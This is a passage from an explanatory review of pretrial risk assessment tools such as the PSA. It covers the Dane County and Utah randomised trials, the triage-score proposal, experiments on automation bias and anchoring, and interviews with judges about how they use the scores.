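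Release recommendations can widen a racial disparity if judges follow them more often for white defendants than for Black defendants, even when following them every time would remove it. Suppose the instrument recommends releasing 100 white and 100 Black defendants, and judges used to release 30 of the white defendants and 20 of the Black defendants. If the recommendations raise those numbers to 50 and 35, the gap grows from 10 to 15. If judges followed every recommendation, they would release all 200 and there would be no gap.

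If judges always followed a tool's recommendations, the remaining racial gap would depend on how often the tool recommended release for each group. New York's instrument recommends release about equally often for each racial group, so following it would nearly close the gap in release on recognizance. In Mecklenburg County, the PSA rated 19 percent of Black defendants and 9 percent of white defendants as high-risk. Judges there already set cash bail equally often for Black and white defendants at the same risk level, and if they followed every recommendation, Black defendants would still face cash bail or detention more often.

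## Randomised trials in working courts

A randomised trial tests whether advice changes judges' decisions by withholding it in a random half of cases. Researchers at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab and their colleagues have run such trials of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, and in four Utah counties. Experiments with bail guidelines took place in Manhattan and Philadelphia decades earlier, but according to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, the Dane County trial was the first real-world trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions.

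### How the trial worked

In Dane County, a court commissioner sets bail at a hearing that typically lasts three to seven minutes. Staff calculated the PSA for every eligible defendant, but gave the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even. According to *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine The Practice, the software automatically suppressed the odd-numbered reports. A clerk issued the numbers in sequence and nobody else knew which came next, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case joined.

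The trial enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each one for two years. Because the split was effectively random, the two halves should be alike in age, record and charge, and in things that no database contains, such as a defendant's manner in court, which studies of court records cannot adjust for. Any difference in results too large to be chance must therefore come from the printout.

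The trial also separates the effect of the PSA from the effects of the reforms that came with it. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020) describe several of these reforms in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, which gives the trial's early results. The county cut the average wait for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, stopped requiring drug tests of every defendant, and began sending text message reminders. These changes applied to both halves of the trial.

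The researchers randomised only whether the commissioner received the PSA printout, and the commissioner still set bail. The trial therefore directly measures the effect of giving the commissioner the PSA. Estimating the effect of bail itself, or how well the PSA would perform if it set bail without a commissioner, requires further assumptions.

### Different decisions, similar outcomes

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. The commissioner's decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. When the commissioner saw the PSA, defendants with high scores had to pay cash bail more often and those with low scores less often. The table shows the decisions for defendants who, like Lee, scored 5 for new arrest.

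| Decision at a new-arrest score of 5 | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

In the first year's data, which cover only each defendant's first arrest, 705 of 943 defendants received a signature bond without the PSA, and 705 of 948 did with it. The PSA printout seems to have changed who received a signature bond more than how many people did.

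Outcomes hardly differed. Police made a new arrest before the case ended in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. There was also no statistically significant difference in violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail or the measures of racial fairness. The similar number of jail days is not very surprising, since most of the extra cash bail at a score of 5 was for small sums that many defendants could presumably pay.

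Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA had no effect on these outcomes and caused no harm, which is a little too strong. The first-year data contain about 40 percent of the enrolled cases, which implies a full trial of roughly 5,000 and a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points on the difference in new arrests. The results are compatible with a fall of 1.5 points or a rise of 3.5, either of which might matter to a county. The trial does rule out a large improvement, and that finding is more credible because Arnold Ventures, which paid for the PSA's development, also helped to fund the research.

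### Why outcomes did not change

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The first is that the PSA predicted weakly in Dane County. Defendants rated high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those rated low risk, and the other scales were similarly weak.

The other is that cash bail prevents very little misconduct. They estimate that only about 5 percent of arrested people would get into trouble on a signature bond but not on cash bail. The remaining 95 percent would behave the same either way.

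If the second explanation is right, the trial had almost no chance of detecting a benefit. At a score of 5, the printout moved 13 of every 100 defendants from a signature bond to cash bail. If bail would prevent an arrest for 5 percent of those 13, the PSA would prevent 0.65 arrests per 100 defendants. A trial would need about 145,000 cases to reliably detect an effect that small. Dane County's trial took in 2,262 in its first year, so at that rate it would have had to run for more than 60 years.

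The 5 percent estimate is less reliable than the comparison of the two halves, because nobody assigned bail at random. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* sets out a method for such estimates, which compares defendants with similar records who received different bail decisions. If 27 of every 100 defendants on signature bonds were arrested again, and 22 of every 100 similar defendants on cash bail were, cash bail would have prevented an arrest for 5 in 100, assuming it never causes one.

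But the commissioner also heard about defendants' jobs, families and years in the community, which are not in the data. If he demanded cash from people who seemed riskier for those reasons, their arrests would make bail look less effective than it is, and the true figure would be above 5 percent.

The amount of bail also seems to matter. In the first-year counts, about 29 percent of people with signature bonds were arrested again, compared with 30 percent of those with cash bail up to about $1,000 and 14 percent of those with higher bail. These figures do not adjust for differences between defendants, but the rate for higher bail is probably low because of time spent in jail, and there is no sign that the small sums the PSA mostly added prevented arrests.

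If the problem is weak prediction, there is reason to look for a better instrument. If bail itself has little effect, a better risk score would not help much with the choice between a signature bond and cash, and the county might gain more from reminders or treatment. Danser and colleagues are checking whether both explanations hold in the lab's trials elsewhere.

### One commissioner, who could learn

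Commissioner Jason Hanson conducted the overwhelming majority of the hearings. The trial therefore measures how the PSA affected his decisions, and another official might have used it better or worse. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges differed widely in how well they used information. More cases from Dane County would have narrowed the margin of error but would not have shown how other judges respond to the PSA.

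Hanson told the researchers that he looked first at the missed-court score and the past absences behind it, then at whether the defendant had an open case, and then at the new-arrest score. He paid little attention to the violence flag. He also gave the grid's recommendation less weight than the scores, because he doubted that the grid was based on evidence. He thought that the PSA improved his decisions. When a researcher asked what he would say if it had no effect on arrests, missed hearings or jail time, he replied, "I'd be astonished." He was sincere, but a judge's confidence in these instruments is not good evidence that they work.

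Hanson also said that, as he grew used to the PSA, he became better at guessing the scores he was not given. Acting on those guesses would carry the PSA's effect into the odd-numbered half, a problem known as spillover. Suppose the PSA reduces signature bonds for some group from 60 to 45 percent, but the commissioner correctly guesses a third of the withheld scores and acts on them. The rate in the odd-numbered half would fall to 55 percent, and the trial would find an effect of 10 points instead of the true 15.

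*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* assumes that seeing the PSA in one case does not affect decisions in others, and presents evidence for this. It uses only first arrests, so a defendant's own earlier case in the trial cannot influence the result, but a commissioner could still learn from other defendants' cases. A trial that randomised judges or whole courts would largely avoid this problem, though it would need many judges or courts.

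Some later analyses also assume that the printout could affect defendants only through the bail decision. Greiner and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, Hanson usually mentioned the PSA when he announced his decision, so defendants could hear about it. Second, when he referred someone for supervision without naming a level, the pretrial office used the grid's level in even-numbered cases and its own judgement in odd-numbered ones. The comparison of 28 and 27 percent does not depend on this assumption, because it includes every effect of the printout.

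### Testing the PSA without a judge

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reanalysed 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County trial. The table shows how often the commissioner's decision matched the PSA's recommendation.

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a signature bond when the PSA recommended one | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Set cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
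| Agreed overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The commissioner agreed with recommendations he had not seen 70 percent of the time, so the printout's own effect was only 5.6 percentage points.

More agreement did not clearly lead to better decisions. The study counts two kinds of error. A false positive is setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a false negative is giving a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble. False positives can't be observed directly because of the selective labels problem, but the trial can still measure how the printout changed their frequency.

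Since the halves are alike, each should contain the same share of people who would have no new arrest if given a signature bond. If more of those people receive a signature bond in one half, fewer of them must receive cash bail there. In a slightly earlier version of the data, 52.4 percent of all defendants in the half without the PSA received a signature bond and had no new arrest, compared with 53.1 percent in the half with it, so false positives fell by 0.7 percentage points. False negatives, which can be observed directly, fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent.

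In total, there were just under two fewer errors per 100 defendants, with a margin of error of about seven by a simple calculation. The study adjusts for defendants' characteristics, which should narrow the margin, and finds no significant improvement for new arrests, violent arrests or missed court dates. A modest gain or loss remains possible.

The study also asks how the PSA would have done if the court had followed every recommendation, although no court in the trial did so. The method works for any set of rules that gives an answer for each defendant. In the half without the PSA:

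1. The commissioner and the PSA agreed on 659 defendants. They made the same errors, so these cases do not affect the comparison.
2. The PSA recommended cash bail for 195 people who received a signature bond. The records show how they behaved. Suppose 55 had a new arrest and 140 did not. The PSA alone would have made 140 false positives that the commissioner avoided, and avoided 55 of his false negatives.
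3. The PSA recommended a signature bond for 89 people who received cash bail. Nobody knows what they would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers calculate the result for the best and worst possibilities.

In the best case for the PSA, all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, so it would have avoided 89 false positives that the commissioner made. Even then, it would have made 51 more false positives overall than he did. Its total number of errors could be anywhere from 4 lower to 174 higher than his, so the comparison is inconclusive on this measure.

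The answer is clearer for violence. If only 10 of the 195 had a violent arrest, the PSA alone would have made between 86 and 264 more errors than the commissioner. In the actual study, which narrows such ranges with data from both halves, the PSA alone also produced more false positives for all three outcomes and more errors overall for violence.

These results depend heavily on the grid, which recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, whereas the commissioner set it for 25 percent when deciding without the PSA. Recommending cash bail that much more often will usually produce more false positives, and a more lenient grid based on the same scores could have produced fewer. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm at equal release rates, which helps explain why they found that most judges' overrides led to worse results.

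The choice also depends on how bad each error is. For violence, the evidence favours the commissioner over the PSA alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a violent arrest. If the violent arrest is considered ten times worse, the evidence is inconclusive. For missed court dates, the evidence favours the commissioner only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as the missed date. The evidence did not favour the PSA alone at any weight tested.

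The best rule the study found was to show the commissioner the PSA only when both scores were fairly high and the defendant had a violence flag. This would reduce errors by about one per 100 defendants.

The study also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, and asked it to decide as a Dane County judge. Llama 3 was harsher than the commissioner and produced more false positives. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because the model is now old and the prompt left out how often local defendants failed and how often the commissioner required cash.

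### The Utah trial

Imai and colleagues report on a similar trial in four Utah counties (Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan). Its design avoids some of Dane County's problems. It randomised by defendant, so a person who came back on a new charge stayed in the same half of the trial. Judges decided from files without a hearing, so defendants had no opportunity to hear about the PSA. The trial left out some people with records from other states because Utah's software could not read them.

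The analysis covers 9,855 first arrests. Here "released" means released on recognizance, and the percentages are shares of all cases in each half.

| PSA's recommendation and judge's decision | PSA withheld | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, released | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Release recommended, not released | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| Release not recommended, released | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Release not recommended, not released | 29.0% | 30.3% |

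The 52.7 percent is a share of all cases in that half, not just those in which the PSA recommended release. The PSA recommended release in 66 percent of cases, and judges, who did not see it, agreed in 13.3 percent of cases, or 20 percent of those with a release recommendation. In the half where judges saw the PSA, it recommended release in 64.1 percent of cases and judges agreed in 18.0 percent, or 28 percent of those with a release recommendation. Showing judges the PSA therefore raised agreement with release recommendations by eight percentage points, but they still rejected more than seven in ten.

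If the PSA did not recommend release, judges released 15 percent of defendants when they did not see the printout and 16 percent when they did.

The increase from 20 to 28 percent is about as large, in relative terms, as Albright's estimate for Kentucky defendants near the cut-off. But judges in the Utah trial received the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

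Whether the PSA makes a court harsher or more lenient depends partly on how its judges decided before adopting it. Utah's judges were much stricter than their grid recommended, so the PSA increased release on recognizance from 18 to 24 percent of all defendants. In Dane County, where the commissioner was more lenient than the local grid recommended, it made cash bail more common for people with high scores.

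The extra releases did not clearly increase crime. An estimated 16 percent of defendants were arrested again without the PSA and 17 percent with it, based on the shares in the table and the arrest rate for each group. The difference is 0.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.5. This is consistent with cash bail preventing few arrests, although a small increase remains possible.

### Triage scores

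Imai and colleagues propose a *triage score* to identify the few people for whom bail makes a difference. The score estimates how a defendant would behave under each possible decision. They define four types of defendant: *safe* (no arrest with or without cash bail), *hopeless* (arrest either way), *preventable* (arrest only without bail) and *backlash* (arrest only with bail). A court then assigns a value to each decision for each type.

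Suppose that a new arrest costs 1 and cash bail costs 0.2, which covers the burden on the defendant and the public.

| Type | Result of release | Result of cash bail | Gain from cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Backlash | 0 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Preventable | −1 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Hopeless | −1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

A grid based on risk scores would treat two groups of 100 defendants alike if both had a 30 percent risk of arrest if released, even if cash bail would produce a net gain in one group and a net loss in the other. If the first group has 70 safe, 25 preventable and 5 hopeless people, cash bail for all of them would gain 20 from the preventable cases and lose 15 on the rest, a net gain of 5. If the second has 70 safe, 5 preventable and 25 hopeless people, cash bail would gain 4 and lose 19, a net loss of 15.

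Nobody can tell which type a particular defendant is, because a judge makes only one decision and the other outcome stays unknown. With these values, however, the average gain per person is

share preventable − share backlash − cost of bail.

The first two terms together are the amount by which bail reduces the arrest rate. A court can estimate that amount by comparing similar defendants who received different decisions, without sorting anyone into types. The comparison is more believable in Utah than in Dane County because the Utah researchers obtained the material that judges had, including the arresting officers' statements. They used a language model to turn those statements into data for the analysis.

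The approach also lets a court count regret, an added loss when the other decision would have ended without an arrest. To keep the result measurable, the researchers have to add regret to the other losses without letting the two interact. As a result, releasing a safe defendant can incur a loss for regret even though nothing went wrong, because cash bail would also have ended without an arrest.

Imai and colleagues used the Utah data to ask whether judges did better with the PSA or without it, and the answer depended on the values the researchers assumed. The worse they assumed cash bail to be, the more often the evidence favoured showing judges the PSA, because seeing it led judges to require cash less often. For many combinations of values, the data favoured neither option. The researchers leave the choice of values to policymakers and have not built a triage score for courts to use.

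Under this formula, if bail prevents an arrest for 5 percent of Dane County defendants and never causes one, requiring it from all of them is worthwhile only if the harm of cash bail is less than a twentieth of the harm of a new arrest. A court could still justify bail for a smaller group in which it prevents arrests more often, but finding that group requires evidence about the effect of bail, which the PSA was not designed to provide.

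## Experiments with hypothetical cases and interviews with judges

The trials in Dane County and Utah measured how much a printout changed judges' decisions, but didn't show why. A judge who agrees with the PSA more often after seeing it may have learned something from the score, or deferred to it, or started to care more about risk. To find out which, some researchers write fictional cases, vary a few details at random and compare the answers. Others ask judges what they do with the scores, or sit in court and watch.

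### Automation bias, anchoring and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* means accepting a machine's advice without checking it. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) describe two forms, failing to notice a system's mistake and following its advice while ignoring evidence against it. *Anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number or option presented, is one possible reason why Kentucky's recommendations changed bail decisions. *Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is the better guide, partly because people forgive a machine's errors less readily than a person's. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes algorithm aversion as too little compliance with a system's advice and automation bias as too much.

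Researchers cannot tell from the rate of agreement whether judges rely too much or too little on recommendations, because the right amount of reliance depends on which recommendations are good. A judge who follows 90 percent of them is not biased if the other 10 percent were the bad ones. A better test is to give people advice that the researcher knows is wrong and count how many follow it. Anchoring is even harder to detect, because a sensible person would also move an estimate towards a good prediction.

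### A poorer defendant and a richer one

Skeem, Scurich and Monahan (2020), in *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants*, asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to choose probation, jail or prison for a fictional man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four randomly assigned versions of the case. The man was either a casual construction labourer who had dropped out of high school or a computer technician with a degree. The file either included or omitted information that put him at moderate to high risk.

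Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, which quotes the paper at length, reports the probability that a judge chose jail or prison.

| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The risk information raised the poorer man's chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points and lowered the richer man's by 15. The average for the two men stayed at about 53 percent, so a court that tracked only its overall incarceration rate would have seen no effect.

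Skeem and colleagues explain the reversal by arguing that poverty can affect a sentence in two opposite ways. It can reduce a defendant's blame, because a hard life partly accounts for the crime, but it can also raise the predicted risk of another crime. Youth has the same two effects. Judges without risk information may have thought mostly about blame, while those who received it may have focused more on the risk of reoffending.

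None of the three habits defined above explains the result well. Judges averse to algorithms would have ignored the risk information. Judges who simply accepted it would have considered the two men equally risky, and the poorer man, whom they seem to have blamed less, should have kept his advantage. Anchoring on the same information might have brought the two rates closer together, but it would not have reversed their order. It looks more like the judges took the score as a cue to think about risk and then relied on their own stereotypes. Skeem and colleagues suggest that the same score may have seemed more alarming when the defendant was the labourer.

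If each version went to about 85 judges, the margin of error on the gap between the two men is roughly 15 points. The gap without risk information could then be due to chance, and the gap with it is only slightly too large to be. Adding risk information changed the gap by about 30 points, with a margin of error of about 21. So the evidence that risk information affected the two men differently is fairly good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The result also needs to be replicated, because it comes from a single experiment and Skeem and colleagues had tentatively expected no such interaction.

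This kind of experiment isolates a cause better than court records can, because the files differ only in the details being tested. But nobody goes to prison, no victim is in the room, and no newspaper will report the sentence. Skeem and colleagues also chose a case on the border between probation and prison, where irrelevant facts can most easily affect the sentence. They expect a weaker effect in a real courtroom, where judges have fuller files and meet the people involved.

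### Lay people who predict with a score

In a 2019 experiment, Green and Chen recruited 554 people through an online job site and asked them each to estimate how likely each of 25 released defendants was to miss court or be arrested again. Everyone read short profiles that included race and gender. Some also saw a score from an algorithm that Green and Chen had built, which used five facts about each defendant and had an AUC of 0.67. Participants earned more for accurate estimates.

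Seeing the score improved people's estimates, but they would have done better to use the score as their estimate. When an estimate of 50 percent or more is counted as a flag, the false positive rate was 17.7 percent for people without the score, 14.8 percent for people with it, and 10.1 percent for the algorithm alone.

Green and Chen also measured how much the score changed people's estimates of risk. Suppose people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30 percent on average, the score is 50 percent, and people who see it estimate 42 percent. The difference between the two estimates is 12 points out of a possible 20, which is an influence of 0.6. The average influence in the experiment was 0.61.

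The score influenced people more when the defendant was Black, but only if it was higher than their unaided estimate. When the score was lower, its influence was about 0.6 for Black and white defendants alike. When it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants, which Green and Chen describe as a 25.9 percent stronger influence. The difference was smaller than that percentage makes it sound. The score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 points for white defendants, and in the main analysis that difference could be due to chance.

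A second, larger disparity was that participants went above the score in 30 percent of predictions about Black defendants and 22 percent of predictions about white defendants. Once Green and Chen controlled for other facts about the defendant, race had no significant association with these departures. Participants went above the score for defendants with long records, even though the score had already counted those records, and long records were more common among the Black defendants. New York judges appear to double-count old warrants in the same way.

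An influence of 0.61 is far from both blind acceptance and aversion. Measured by accuracy, participants relied on the score too little. Of the 156 people who described their method, the ten who said they had followed the score completely did best and the nine who said they had ignored it did worst, though these groups are tiny. About half the 156 had started from the score and adjusted it. This is consistent with anchoring, but it was also a reasonable approach because the score predicted better than they did, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

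The timing of the advice may matter. *Man and machine* cites a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which algorithmic advice led participants to change their predictions in only 7 percent of cases. Once people have settled on an answer, they may anchor on it instead of on the advice. A court that wanted judges to think for themselves could test this by having them record a provisional decision before they open the risk report.

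Green and Chen's participants could not tell when to rely on risk scores, though defenders of the scores often say that judges can. Those who were more confident in their predictions did worse, and participants' ratings of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw. Judges have more experience, but without regular feedback they may do no better.

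### Whether a score makes risk count for more

Skeem and colleagues could not tell whether risk information changed how dangerous each defendant seemed or how much weight that danger was given in the sentence. An earlier experiment with 83 law students had the same limitation. Seeing a risk assessment made the students harsher towards a high-risk defendant and more lenient towards a low-risk one, but this could have happened for either reason.

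In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tried to separate the two explanations. They recruited 2,140 lay people, 1,040 of whom worked on bail cases. Estimating a defendant's risk just before deciding on release would itself draw a person's attention to risk, so Green and Chen gave the two tasks to different people. About a quarter of the participants estimated risk, and the others chose between detention and release. Half of each group saw a risk score, shown as a percentage without a recommendation. Green and Chen then used the average estimate for each defendant as a proxy for what the people deciding his case believed about his risk.

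Perceived risk had a stronger effect on decisions when the score was shown. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Green and Chen's model implies that showing the score lowered the chance of detention from about 28 to 22 percent for a defendant whose perceived risk was 30 percent, and raised it from about 70 to 79 percent for one whose perceived risk was 60 percent.

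Participants did not notice the change. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

This is the most direct evidence that a score can change a person's priorities as well as their predictions, and it fits Skeem and colleagues' account of the labourer and the technician. Green and Chen argue that their data rule out one rival explanation, that the score merely made people surer of their estimates. A statistical artefact may still account for part of the effect. Suppose that people without a score put a defendant's risk anywhere from 10 to 50 percent, with an average of 30. Those who put it at 50 may well detain him. If a score brings everybody's estimate close to 30, almost nobody detains him. The detention rate falls while the average estimate stays at about 30 percent, although nobody gives risk any more weight.

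Green and Chen emphasise the effect on racial disparity. In their simulations, the change in how people weighed risk widened the gap between Black and white detention rates by 1.9 percentage points, but it lowered both rates, by 3.0 points for Black defendants and 4.9 points for white defendants. Whether that counts as a harm depends on whether one cares more about the gap or about how many Black defendants are in jail.

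The other 1,100 participants, who decided on applications for home improvement loans, responded differently. The score lowered the average estimated risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 percent, but participants rejected about as many applicants as before. Green and Chen conclude that the score made participants more cautious at every level of risk. Participants may instead have been rejecting roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants, however high or low the estimated risks were. In either case, better predictions did not lead to the decisions one would expect from them, and an effect found in one setting may not carry over to another.

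### The wording of the score

If scores work partly by directing attention, their wording might matter. An official can describe the same defendant as having an 80 percent chance of success or a 20 percent chance of failure, and can write "20 percent" or "20 out of 100 people". Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, varied both the framing and the number format in fictional cases read by 246 people who work in pretrial courts. They also varied the level of risk and whether the defendant was Black or white.

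Neither choice of wording changed the recommendations. The study spread 246 people over sixteen combinations, so it could have missed a small effect, but it gives courts little reason to expect that redesigning the report would change recommendations much.

When the person was white, participants were more likely to recommend conditions rather than unconditional release if the risk was high. Zottola and colleagues found no such difference when the person was Black. This is weaker evidence of a racial difference than it may seem, because the smaller of two similar effects can easily fall short of statistical significance. If the result is real, a low score helps a Black defendant less than a white one. Participants may have distrusted the score selectively, or they may have tended to give Black defendants much the same advice whatever their score. The experiment does not distinguish between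 these explanations.

### What judges say about their reasons

In interviews, judges can describe pressures that no hypothetical case reproduces, but their explanations may be rationalisations. Green and Chen's participants did not realise that the score had changed how they decided. *Man and machine* describes a 1975 study of bail by Ebbesen and Konečni, in which judges said they considered many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule with only two factors best described the bail decisions of three-quarters of the participants.

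Judges' answers about how they use risk scores should be treated with caution. In a 2019 national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, 79 percent of judges said that their decisions were always or often consistent with the algorithmic recommendations. Utah judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rejected more than seven in ten of its recommendations to release. Because these are different judges, the figures do not prove that anyone misreported, but they show why surveys cannot replace counts of judges' actual decisions.

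The sociologist Sino Esthappan interviewed 27 judges for *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*. The judges worked in four large urban courts in different parts of the United States, each with its own risk assessment instrument. They made up 44 percent of the judges who handled bail hearings in those courts. Esthappan also interviewed prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

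The judges described three pressures. The first was the caseload, with hearings most often taking about five minutes. A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown said that when he has time, he looks for the reasons behind a high score and decides whether he agrees, but when he has rushed into court unprepared, he goes straight to the score. This is the closest any interview comes to automation bias, and it seems to depend more on the day's workload than on his trust in the instrument. Judge Williams found very high and very low scores useful, but middle scores much less so.

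The law also put pressure on judges by requiring them to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions that would do so. Many resolved this conflict by looking at the charge. Judge Garcia described rejecting a high score for a 62-year-old accused of possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long record. Esthappan later watched her detain a low-scoring man whose case involved a high-capacity ammunition magazine.

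Judges also feared seeing someone they had released in the news, and two of the four courts had judges who stood for re-election. Judge Hall admitted citing the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted in jail. Most of the hearings that Esthappan watched opened with a statement that a validated risk assessment guided the judge's decisions, but judges who disliked a score would set it aside in a ruling that began with "despite". Such remarks fit the theory that a recommendation shields judges from blame, which Albright tested on Kentucky's court records.

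Esthappan concludes that judges invoke scores selectively and that this lends legitimacy to punitive decisions. The first claim has strong support, but the second is less secure because several of the judges' examples are lenient. Judge Hall used a score to release someone, Judge Garcia rejected one that she thought too harsh, and Judge Miller recommended trusting the score over one's gut when granting release on recognizance. Interviews also cannot establish how often each kind of case occurs, and Esthappan acknowledges that the study does not systematically measure the effect on release.

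Judges who cite scores selectively may also differ greatly in how much the scores influence them. A judge who has already decided and then looks for support has not been influenced at all, while Judge Brown on a busy day has been influenced a great deal, though both might cite the score in court in the same words.

### Courts that ignored or resisted the scores

Angèle Christin, another sociologist, observed prosecutors and judges who had a pretrial risk instrument. According to Esthappan's summary of that work, judges in one southern courtroom saw the scores as a way to supervise them and make their job less skilled, and they effectively ignored the scores. Court officers sometimes adjusted the inputs until the result matched their own opinion. Christin and Sarah Brayne, who studied the police, found that resistance was strongest where managers could also use the technology to monitor staff.

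This kind of resistance differs from algorithm aversion as psychologists usually study it, in which laboratory participants lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The judges Christin watched could lose discretion even if the instrument was accurate, and perhaps especially then, since accuracy strengthens the argument for limiting their discretion.

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Dasha Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in five Pennsylvania counties about the sentencing instrument that the state introduced in July 2020. Only two said they consulted it regularly, and neither could recall a case in which it had changed what they did.

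The instrument adds up points for age, gender, criminal record and type of offence to give a total from 0 to 18, but the judge never sees it. The state's sentencing commission removed the scores from the form after more than 100 mostly hostile public submissions. If the defendant's risk is low or high, a small box now reads "Additional Information", which means the judge should consider ordering a background report before sentencing. If the risk is typical, the box reads "NA".

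Some judges were already in the habit of ordering these reports in every trial case, while others almost never ordered them, and nearly half thought the reports contained little useful information. Several could not find the box on the form. One did not believe that the county had such an instrument and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Training had coincided with the start of the pandemic, and Pruss came to doubt how well training works in general when a judge mentioned being in an online course while they were talking.

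About half the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and one told Pruss they had been elected "to be a judge, not a robot". But a small majority supported using risk instruments at some stage of a case. Of the four strongest supporters, only one regularly looked at the instrument Pruss studied. Pruss therefore attributes its limited use less to distrust than to county customs, compromises made in designing the form, and poor communication.

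Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and Pruss openly campaigns against this kind of technology. Neither fact is likely to have produced the main finding, because the judges who agreed were probably more interested in risk instruments than their colleagues, and the commission's own figures show no change in how often judges ordered reports.

However, the case is a poor test of how judges respond to risk scores, because the judges never received one. They ignored a two-word prompt to order a report that many of them did not value. Ignoring it may have helped some defendants, because a report can take 60 days or longer, and a low-risk person who would otherwise get a short sentence might spend that time in jail waiting for it.

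### Explaining the PSA to judges

If judges ignore scores because they don't understand them, an explanation might help. Yacoby and colleagues tested this with eight sitting judges from two states that use the PSA. The judges thought aloud while deciding fictional cases based on real ones from Iowa. After each decision, they saw a *counterfactual explanation*, which names a small change to the defendant's details that would have changed the recommendation. Under Dane County's old grid, for example, Lee's explanation could be that the PSA would recommend a signature bond instead of cash bail if he were 23.

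All eight judges misunderstood the explanations, thinking the facts had changed and they now had a slightly different defendant. When an explanation mentioned a hypothetical pending charge, one judge wanted to know what the charge was. In a real case, a judge who made this mistake could jail someone over a conviction that did not exist. Yacoby and colleagues gave the last four judges a longer introduction with examples, after which nearly all could say correctly what the explanations meant. They still got confused when they saw the explanations in particular cases.

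When the judges did understand the explanations, they ignored them. One asked why something that had not happened should affect the decision. Yacoby and colleagues trace this to legal training. Lawyers often ask what would have happened if a person had acted differently, but they have no reason to ask what score a formula would have given somebody else.

The judges had a point that Lee is not 23, but the explanation is still useful because it shows that only his age keeps him from a signature bond. A judge who thinks the PSA gives too much weight to youth could use this as a reason to depart from the recommendation. Only one of the eight judges came close to this reasoning, saying that a large jump in the recommendation after a small change would raise doubts about the arithmetic behind it.

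The judges' comments on the PSA were inconsistent. Most said they looked at the charge and the defendant's record and paid little attention to the scores. One said he or she never looked at the recommendations. Yet two of those who put the case details first also described deferring to the PSA, one when the recommendation was at either extreme and the other for the sake of consistency. Yacoby and colleagues suspect that the PSA influences judges more than they realise, perhaps through anchoring, and note that judges who value their independence have a motive to play down its influence. This is plausible, but eight people thinking aloud are not enough to establish it. Testing it would have required a second group who decided the same cases without the PSA.

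One judge reported being asked to defer to the PSA so that researchers could assess how well it worked. The PSA's owner says that judges are free to disregard its recommendations. One of Yacoby's colleagues, who had attended the training, remembered judges being told that they kept full discretion, but that nobody could evaluate the recommendations if judges never followed them. The judge had apparently taken this as an instruction, and said that following it sometimes led to conditions that seemed a lot to ask of the defendant.

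## Court rulings, an official inspection and the laws

Few high courts have ruled on risk scores. The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016.

### State v. Loomis

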